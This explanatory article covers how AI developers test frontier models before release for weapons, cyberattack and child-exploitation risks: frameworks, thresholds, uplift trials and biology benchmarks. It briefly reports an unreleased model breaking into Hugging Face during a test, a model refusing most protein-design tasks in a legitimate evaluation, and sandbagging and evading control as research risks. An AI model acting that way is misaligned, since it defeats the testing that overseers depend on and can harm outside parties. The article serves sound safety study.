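# Testing AI models for weapons, cyberattack and child-exploitation risks before release

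## What is tested before an AI model is released?

In pre-release safety testing, an AI developer checks whether a new model could help someone cause serious harm and whether its safeguards would keep malicious users from getting that help. The harms covered here are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies began publishing formal rules for this testing in September 2023, and California law now requires the largest developers to have such rules and follow them.

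Testing focuses on frontier models, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A single model can draft contracts, fix computer programs and suggest why a laboratory culture died.

This breadth creates risk because the same abilities can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that can work out why a vaccine researcher's cultures keep dying can also help someone trying to grow a pathogen as a weapon. A model that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or an intruder exploit them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes biological capability as something that can unlock cures and also lower the barriers to making weapons. A developer who tries to remove a model's dangerous abilities tends to remove some useful ones too. CSAM is partly different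 because the model's output can itself be the harmful material, rather than advice that someone still has to act on.

### Ability and protection

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and account controls stop harmful use. The two evaluations can give different results for the same model.

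Suppose a school buys a homework tutor built on a language model, with an instruction to explain things but never to write a pupil's essay. One tester switches the instruction off and asks for twenty essays, and teachers give all of them failing marks. The tutor passes this capability evaluation because it lacks the worrying ability. Another tester leaves the instruction on, plays a persistent pupil, and gets an essay most afternoons, so the tutor fails its safeguard evaluation. The school can live with this for a while, since no pupil gains much by handing in a failing essay. But if the supplier ships a new version that writes top-grade essays and relies on the same instruction, persistent pupils will be able to get top-grade essays from it.

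A low score on a capability evaluation is reassuring, although most people read low scores on AI tests as bad. The example also shows that developers usually test for ability first because a model that can't do the harmful thing needs much less safeguarding.

Red teaming, in which people or programs play the part of an attacker or abuser, can serve either purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts these interactive exercises with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can easily repeat and compare across models. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* also distinguishes safeguard tests that try to get past a model's protections in general from those that try to get one kind of hazardous information, such as help with creating novel pathogens.

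### The if-then rule

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that names the severe risks the company tests for, its thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025.

Pre-release testing centres on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development when they aren't. In its example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must have no easy way to get that help from it. Part of the appeal is political, because people can agree to the same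 rule whether they expect dangerous models next year or never. For sceptics, it should require little beyond running the tests. The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) had already asked for similar commitments, with thresholds fixed beforehand, specific protections tied to each, and readiness to pause.

In practice, if-then commitments are real constraints in some frameworks and closer to planning tools in others. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting release and eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic, which published the earliest framework, has since softened its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February 2026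 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer stopped by itself, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

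### From threat to release

The frameworks use different vocabularies but describe roughly the same order of work.

Before testing a model, each company decides which harms to test for. Companies set their own criteria, and the threshold is high. OpenAI, for example, reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This high threshold is probably one reason companies mostly cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in other policies. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only Cohere's lists child sexual exploitation as a threat.

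A threat model describes how an AI model could contribute to harm. It sets out who the attacker is, what they already know, where they would get stuck, and what the AI would change. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works backwards from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm to the minimal set of abilities a model would need to get someone there. Carnegie's example assumes one particular path, in which the model replaces a human expert adviser and so increases the number of people who could succeed. Getting the threat model right matters a lot, because an AI model that answers every question perfectly may change little if the real obstacle is obtaining materials.

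**Building the tests.** The ideal experiment is easy to describe. Give determined people with no special training some basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and see how many in each group produce the weapon. Nobody can run it, for obvious reasons, so testers settle for approximations. The Carnegie Endowment lists several, from the most telling to the most practical:

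- Volunteers carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of the real thing. This is informative, slow and expensive.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI over a chat channel, which shows at which steps advice matters most. Testers can then turn the transcripts into quicker tests.
- The model answers questions about chemistry or biology. In 2024 this was the most common kind of test by far.

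The ideal experiment would measure uplift: how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search alone. The arithmetic is the same for a harmless task. Suppose 100 people who have never repaired a bicycle each get one with slipping gears and two hours to fix it. Fifty may only search the internet, and the other fifty may also ask the model. If 15 people (30%) succeed in the search-only group and 27 (54%) succeed in the group with the model, the uplift is 24 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 1.8 times the baseline rate.

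That number is uncertain because each group had only fifty people, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 5 points to about 43. The result also depends on the baseline. If the comparison group had owned a good illustrated repair manual and 25 of them had succeeded, the same model would show an uplift of 4 points. Companies choose different baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison. A model's score on a written quiz about gears doesn't measure uplift, since a beginner may be unable to describe the fault well enough to get the right answer from the model.

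Developers can test any of the versions of a model they save during training, called checkpoints. Google assesses various checkpoints before and after release, and does so again when a later version has meaningful new abilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and also tests an earlier checkpoint when its forecasts point to severe risk during development. Testing early gives developers more time to build good protections.

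A model may score poorly on a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, computing time or further training. Testers also often use a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, and an attacker who gets past the refusals could still obtain it. OpenAI says it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest available settings and supporting software, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

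That caution seems right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that performance depends heavily on the prompts and examples in a test, which makes it hard to show with high confidence that a model *cannot* do something. Testers can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting the model reason step by step before answering.

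**Comparing the results with the thresholds.** A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in words rather than test scores, at which the framework requires stronger protections. OpenAI therefore also sets indicative thresholds, which are scores on particular tests that suggest a model may have reached that level. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside specialists.

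Most quick tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but doing well on them does not show that it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, acknowledges this and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold for dangerous capability because it could not rule that out. Google builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds" designed to trigger before a model reaches the critical level.

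Developers add protections against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, watching accounts for signs of misuse, and limiting some abilities to vetted users. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

Safeguard evaluations then test the model's protections. For each protection, OpenAI chooses a way to measure how well it works and a level it has to reach. The Carnegie Endowment describes a red-team version, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous help from the protected model and certifies the protections only if the team fails. Any danger that remains despite the protections is the residual risk.

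At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on release, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google considers how well the model's protections work, how widely it will release the model, and what the public can already do with similar models. Neither company uses a formula to turn test scores into a decision, and Google acknowledges "some level of subjective analysis". Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

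A **system card** is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its safety tests and their results. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to disclosing the scope of testing, the capability results in each risk area and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact details for safety or to protect intellectual property. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards relate across its models.

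A company may have to reassess a model it has already released, for example when it decides to let customers train the model further. Protections have also been starting earlier in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, starts with containing models in sealed-off computing environments during research, then covers testing and close monitoring when staff use them, before turning to misuse by the public. The rules also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework.

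### Who does the testing

Company staff do most of the testing work. They write the threat models, run the automated tests and assemble the reports for the people deciding on release. Contracted biologists and security researchers provide expertise the staff lack. They write questions, provide human scores to compare with the model's, and play the role of attackers. Some outside firms run whole studies. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, also test models.

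Developers mostly set the terms on which outsiders take part in testing. OpenAI commits to independent evaluation when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where a company can't do the testing alone, because much of the knowledge a tester would need is classified.

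## How are the risk areas chosen?

No single body decides which dangers an AI developer must test for. OpenAI uses five published criteria, Google works backwards from possible disasters, and governments have written their own lists. Nearly all the lists include biological weapons, but they differ over nuclear weapons, manipulation and, more surprisingly, cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's five criteria

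OpenAI sorts worrying abilities into two groups. For a Tracked Category, it tests every covered release and prepares protections for the day a model reaches a threshold. For a Research Category, it studies the threat and tries to develop better tests, but sets no capability threshold. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible.* There is an identifiable chain of causes leading from the AI ability to a severe harm.
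- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new.* Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
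- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The "net new" test considers scale and cost as well as the outcome. Skilled fraudsters could already write a convincing scam letter in 2021, so a model that writes one adds nothing new. But a model that held a million tailored conversations at once for a few dollars might qualify.

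A risk must meet every criterion to be tracked. For example, a gradual loss of public trust in the news could be plausible, large and new, but still not qualify because it builds slowly and people may have time to respond.

Three categories currently meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. OpenAI worries that self-improvement could make abilities grow faster than the company's oversight. Chemistry and biology share a category, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both, because biological weapons could do more damage.

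The Research Categories include nuclear and radiological capability and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. They also include sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. Sandbagging harms nobody directly, but it could make tests in every other category unreliable.

The criteria leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI calls the process a "holistic risk assessment" and draws on its own research, outside academics, industry bodies and the US government. It explains some of its choices but does not publish how it assessed every category against each criterion, so outsiders can't easily check why it decided that one risk met the criteria and another didn't.

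### Google's paths to severe harm

Google's staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal lists, their own expertise and outside research, and pick out those that could cause significant or severe harm. They then trace the paths to each harm to identify a Critical Capability Level, the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it.

Suppose the harm is selling a forged painting to a museum. The forger needs a convincing picture, old canvas, a record of past owners and a dealer who asks few questions. A language model can't supply the canvas or the dealer, but it might invent the ownership records. If forgeries usually fail because of poor paperwork, testers would watch for the ability to write records that would satisfy an archivist, which a model could lack even if it knew everything about Vermeer.

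This method gives testers a clear target, but it depends on someone thinking of the right path. If a forger could skip the paperwork by selling through a chain of small auctions, the archivist test would miss the danger. Google says it continues to look for other areas where serious risks may arise.

Google has so far identified four risk areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area covering automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions. In April 2026 Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less extreme risks at lower levels of ability. It has set these for CBRN and for AI research and misalignment. OpenAI uses "tracked" differently, to describe a whole category of risk.

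Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's checklist, but it requires each Risk Report to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the worst potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

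The resulting list has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers the automation of research in important fields, for now mainly AI research. Cyberattack has no threshold, although Anthropic tests its models for cyberattack ability. A company may therefore work on a risk that its safety framework leaves out, but the framework then contains no if-then promise about that risk.

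### Lists in public commitments and law

The first widely shared list came from the White House. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments there to test their models internally and with outside experts. They promised to give significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting models to tools, including control of physical systems
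- models' capacity to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

The commitments named radiological risks but not nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2023) described its first Preparedness Framework, published that December, as one of the ways it was meeting the commitments.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, but the text didn't specify which risks, which left the choice to the developers. In a separate statement at the same summit, ministers did name some severe risks, including models that help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

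The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

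California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk with figures. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

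- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's wording on cyberattacks is narrow, so a criminal who closely directs a model through a break-in may fall outside the definition, even though many company tests are designed for that kind of attacker. The law also excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, an exclusion similar to OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

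Because of these laws, some companies now have two lists of risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts the EU Code's four risks and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The $1 billion figure is hundreds of times lower than the financial figure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would count as a systemic risk under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall below "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework.

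OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the compliance document in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise keeps its own definition of catastrophic risk and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Laws have so far added to the companies' own lists of risks without replacing them.

### What companies added and dropped

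OpenAI's original 2023 list covered cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The grouping was partly practical, because separate categories let specialists build tests and protections for their own field, and the company wanted a fairly compact list.

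OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk areas in April 2025. In 2023, its highest persuasion level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which the company called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. When it dropped the category, OpenAI said persuasion risks did not meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as reliable labels showing where content came from.

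OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion risks to other policies, including investigations into influence operations and restrictions on using the company's products for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported that some commentators praised the clearer risk categories, while others objected to removing persuasion from the framework. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be "shifting its approach".

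OpenAI's explanation is only partly convincing. Monitoring after release is probably better than a laboratory test at finding an influence campaign, because a persuasive article looks ordinary until 300 accounts post versions of it. But which protection works best doesn't explain why the nation-controlling model described in 2023 would no longer count as a severe risk. OpenAI also chose not to make persuasion a Research Category, which would have kept it under study within the framework.

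OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capability a Research Category, mainly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and a would-be builder faces physical obstacles. The greatest of these is obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about such weapons and tests those refusals.

OpenAI split up its old "model autonomy" category at the same time. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list because OpenAI considered it a distinct risk with its own tests. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research topics because their threat models were less mature.

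Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google added a similar risk area to its own. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced a level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. They said the change built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The two companies therefore disagreed, in the same year, about whether such abilities belonged in a severe-risk framework.

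Harmful manipulation later returned as one of the four risks in a separate OpenAI document, its 2026 framework for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and still expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic first expanded its weapons thresholds and then narrowed them. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's post about the rewrite explains why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. The reasons OpenAI gave could also apply to Anthropic, but that is a guess.

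The table below compares the main lists. "Research" means that OpenAI studies the area without setting a capability threshold.

| List | Biological and chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Autonomy and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Yes | Radiological only | Yes | No | Self-replication |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
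| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Research | Yes | No | Self-improvement; others research |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| California, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Without meaningful human oversight | No | Evading control; some autonomous crimes |
| Google, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

As of early December 2026, Google's current framework appears to be version 3.1, from 17 April. Anthropic's is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July and still listed as current on the company's policy page after an update on 2 December.

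In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, Version 2 of which dates from April 2025. Constantin reported two causes for the rewrite. An upcoming model called Astra seemed close to the framework's highest cyber threshold, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

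The break-in also shows how hard it is to keep risk categories separate. OpenAI tracks cyberattack ability, but it had listed the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction as a research topic. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing framework in *Path to Astra* and judged that Astra had met the highest cyber threshold. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework as work in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework yet.

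### Why child exploitation is mostly handled elsewhere

Apart from Cohere, the companies in METR's comparison cover child sexual exploitation mainly in their usage policies and content rules. This reflects a different kind of rule and doesn't mean that the companies consider the risk minor.

A severe-risk threshold allows a model to have some dangerous ability. For example, a biology model may explain how viruses spread, and the developer needs special protections only when the model's help becomes good enough to matter. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has no such threshold because it is illegal, and a company could not defend producing it by showing that the model made only a little or that the images were poor.

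OpenAI's criteria fit child exploitation badly. The harm to a child can be irremediable, but a single case, however terrible, falls far below the company's bar for severity. The "net new" criterion is also irrelevant, because a new abusive image is illegal whether or not someone could have made it in 2021.

For biological weapons, testers want to know the uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the model than without it. For child sexual abuse material, the main question is whether the safeguards prevent the model from producing it, because no baseline or expert score would make the output acceptable. Testers also can't switch off the model's refusals and count the results, since producing the material could itself be a crime.

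Which models need testing also depends on the risk area. A developer may reasonably skip a weapons assessment for a small model far behind the frontier. But a small image generator may still be able to produce CSAM, so it needs protections against that however weak its other capabilities are.

Occasional failures matter more for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than for weapons, because one successful request can be a complete offence. A single answer is unlikely to enable a beginner to make a weapon. When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it explained that its main weapons threat involved large numbers of people getting access to models without safeguards.

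Testing cannot prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and none succeeds. By a standard 95% calculation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If abusers make 200,000 similar attempts in a month, about 200 could succeed. "No tolerated level" is therefore a rule the company must follow, and the company still needs monitoring, reporting and quick repairs for the failures its tests miss.

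Companies also use prohibited-content rules for some weapons risks. OpenAI, for example, enforces refusals on nuclear weapons without having a nuclear capability threshold. A company that removes a subject from its tracked list can still forbid it to users, but is no longer committed to measuring the underlying ability and holding back a release if protections aren't ready.

### Objections to the choice of risks

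OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can be measured. Its main explanation for moving nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories was that a company can't study them fully outside a classified setting. Critics can fairly object that this requirement favors risks that are easy to test, since a risk is no smaller when nobody knows how to test for it.

OpenAI argues that a threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has reached it. Its Research Categories are meant to cover the remaining risk areas while it develops threat models and tests that would allow them to be tracked. This is sensible as long as some areas do go on to be tracked. Google took a different approach with manipulation, adding the risk first and continuing to improve the measurements afterwards.

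Even biology, the best-studied risk area, has turned out to be hard to measure. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing them isn't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. If a risk area had to be measurable to be chosen, biology might now be hard to justify.

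Another complaint is about who writes the lists. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argued in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety. They described overlapping communities whose members reinforce one another's views through forums, forecasting, research and prizes, then carry those views into companies and government.

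The companies appear to have drawn on one another's work. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria and that two of its own internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Google cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum as part of the discussion behind its policy. Companies can have good reasons to learn from each other, but their similar lists are weaker evidence than they would be if each company had worked separately.

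Developers can reply that they consult more widely than this. OpenAI says it considers the views of academic researchers, independent specialists and the US government, among others. Lawmakers in Europe and California have also chosen many of the same risks. The lawmakers' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic says the principles behind the companies' voluntary standards helped inform early AI policy.

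The chosen risks may still be the right ones, since governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before language models existed. The complaint is stronger for omitted risks, because people outside this circle might have chosen different ones.

The most obvious omissions are harms that are already happening. Bias and discrimination were on the White House list in 2023, but none of the three companies' current severe-risk frameworks has a threshold for them. Large-scale fraud can also fall outside the thresholds. If criminals used a model to take $500 from each of four million people, the $2 billion loss would be far below OpenAI's figure for severe harm. California's figure might not apply either, because the losses could be spread over many separate incidents.

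The companies reply that a severe-risk framework is only part of their safety work. OpenAI says it also addresses many harms below its threshold, which it set high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This division of labour is reasonable if the other policies also have staff, tests and consequences. Outsiders will often find that harder to check, because those policies don't usually include public thresholds or conditions for delaying a release.

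Some critics say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but the experiments didn't examine how companies divide their testing staff's limited time between the two kinds of risk.

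## How is help with biological weapons measured?

Developers and outside testers measure this help in five main ways. In three of them, the model answers knowledge questions, troubleshoots failed experiments, or works as an agent, planning its own steps and using software with little human direction. In the other two, people use the model to write plans or to do harmless laboratory work. Tests with people come closer to the real danger but take much longer.

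A laboratory trial can cost about as much as a question set, but testers can put the same questions to every new model. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organiser of the largest laboratory trial so far puts its cost at $1.9 million, and the cost of two well-known question sets at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial also needed four people's full attention for over a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

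### Knowledge questions

In the cheapest tests, a model answers biology questions, usually multiple-choice, and a computer marks the answers. As with other quick tests, a low score is more informative than a high one, because textbooks contain many of the same facts and have not enabled their readers to make weapons.

For some years, low test scores were the main evidence that models gave little help with biological weapons. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023. They have since approached perfect marks on most of the published multiple-choice sets.

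Testers have responded with harder questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, wrote 96 questions that require knowledge only a handful of specialists have. The model answers in its own words, and a marking scheme lists what each answer must include and which mistakes it must avoid. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model scored 68%, higher than any specialist who took the test.

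Harder questions still separate strong models from weaker ones, but they aren't necessarily more relevant to weapons. A beginner whose cells keep dying needs ordinary advice, not an obscure fact about evolution. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test items are no longer informative about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

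### Troubleshooting questions

Troubleshooting questions test whether a model could take a supervisor's place in working out why laboratory work failed. The reason is often something that nobody wrote down, and someone working in secret can't ask a supervisor about it as a student could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the lack of this "tacit knowledge", which people normally pick up by doing the work, as a likely bottleneck for beginners.

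The best-known benchmark is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical work with viruses and leave out overtly hazardous material. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

This marking is strict. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would earn credit on only about 21% of seven-statement questions (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

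OpenAI cites SecureBio's results for 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert, when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored about 54%, and in September OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a figure not corrected for refusals.

The newest assessment shows less improvement than earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, reports mixed changes across its biology tests and no clear jump in performance.

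The marking rule makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. On the same seven-statement question, a model would need to judge about 92% of statements correctly to score 56%, and experts would need about 80% to score 22%. A model could therefore score two and a half times as high as experts without being two and a half times as good at virology. The smaller advantage is still real, since one wrong decision can ruin weeks of work.

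Scores also depend on which questions a tester uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a 279-question version of the test and excluded the 172 questions that need images. Experts averaged 21.1% on the remaining questions. A score on that subset isn't comparable with a score on the full test, which also requires interpreting images.

OpenAI runs other troubleshooting tests that remove some of the help a multiple-choice format gives. For one, it rewrote 108 questions so that the model must explain in its own words how to fix a deliberate error in a procedure. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the expert-based mark on this test. Another test uses questions whose answers a model can't simply recall from the internet. Scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had personally used, changed several steps in any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about each.

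A strong result on any of these tests shows that a model can diagnose a problem that an expert has described well. It doesn't show that a beginner would notice the problem, include the right details in a question, or be able to fix it.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, testers give the model data, software and a goal, then score the finished work. SecureBio's tasks include writing code to run a laboratory robot and using specialised AI tools to design proteins. In another task, the model must rebuild a published biology tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions achieved, on average, 82% of the original tools' published performance.

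These tests reveal weaknesses that a quiz would miss. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes failed because of indentation errors in its code. The model also refused so many of the protein-design tasks that the testers could draw few conclusions from the rest.

Some newer tests use messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that charts and images chosen for publication leave out much of the ambiguity scientists face every day.

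Other agent tests assess help for people who already have expertise. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads the background to each experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. Another test, by the firm Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone, using harmless stand-in organisms.

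Agent tasks give the most direct evidence about the part of biology done on a computer, which is growing as laboratories automate. But simulations don't capture the mistakes people make in physical lab work, such as spilling a sample, misreading a label or forgetting to feed the cells.

### Trials on paper

The tests described so far don't include a person using the model. In a planning trial, one group has the model and the internet, another has only the internet, and specialists grade the plans each group writes. The difference in grades is an estimate of uplift.

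OpenAI ran an early version and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker restrictions. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain them.

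The same month, the American research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which 36 people played attackers in small teams. Compared with plans from teams that had only the internet, plans from teams using one model scored slightly worse and plans from teams using a second model scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used ordinary public models, which often refused to help, so the study tested the models and their safeguards together.

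Both studies were reassuring about the models of 2023. They were much too small to rule out a modest effect, and they soon went out of date.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, came out differently. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model averaged 63% on the graders' scale, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, an uplift of about 2.5 times. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. The trial had very few participants, though, so a couple of unusually good or bad plans could have moved the averages a lot.

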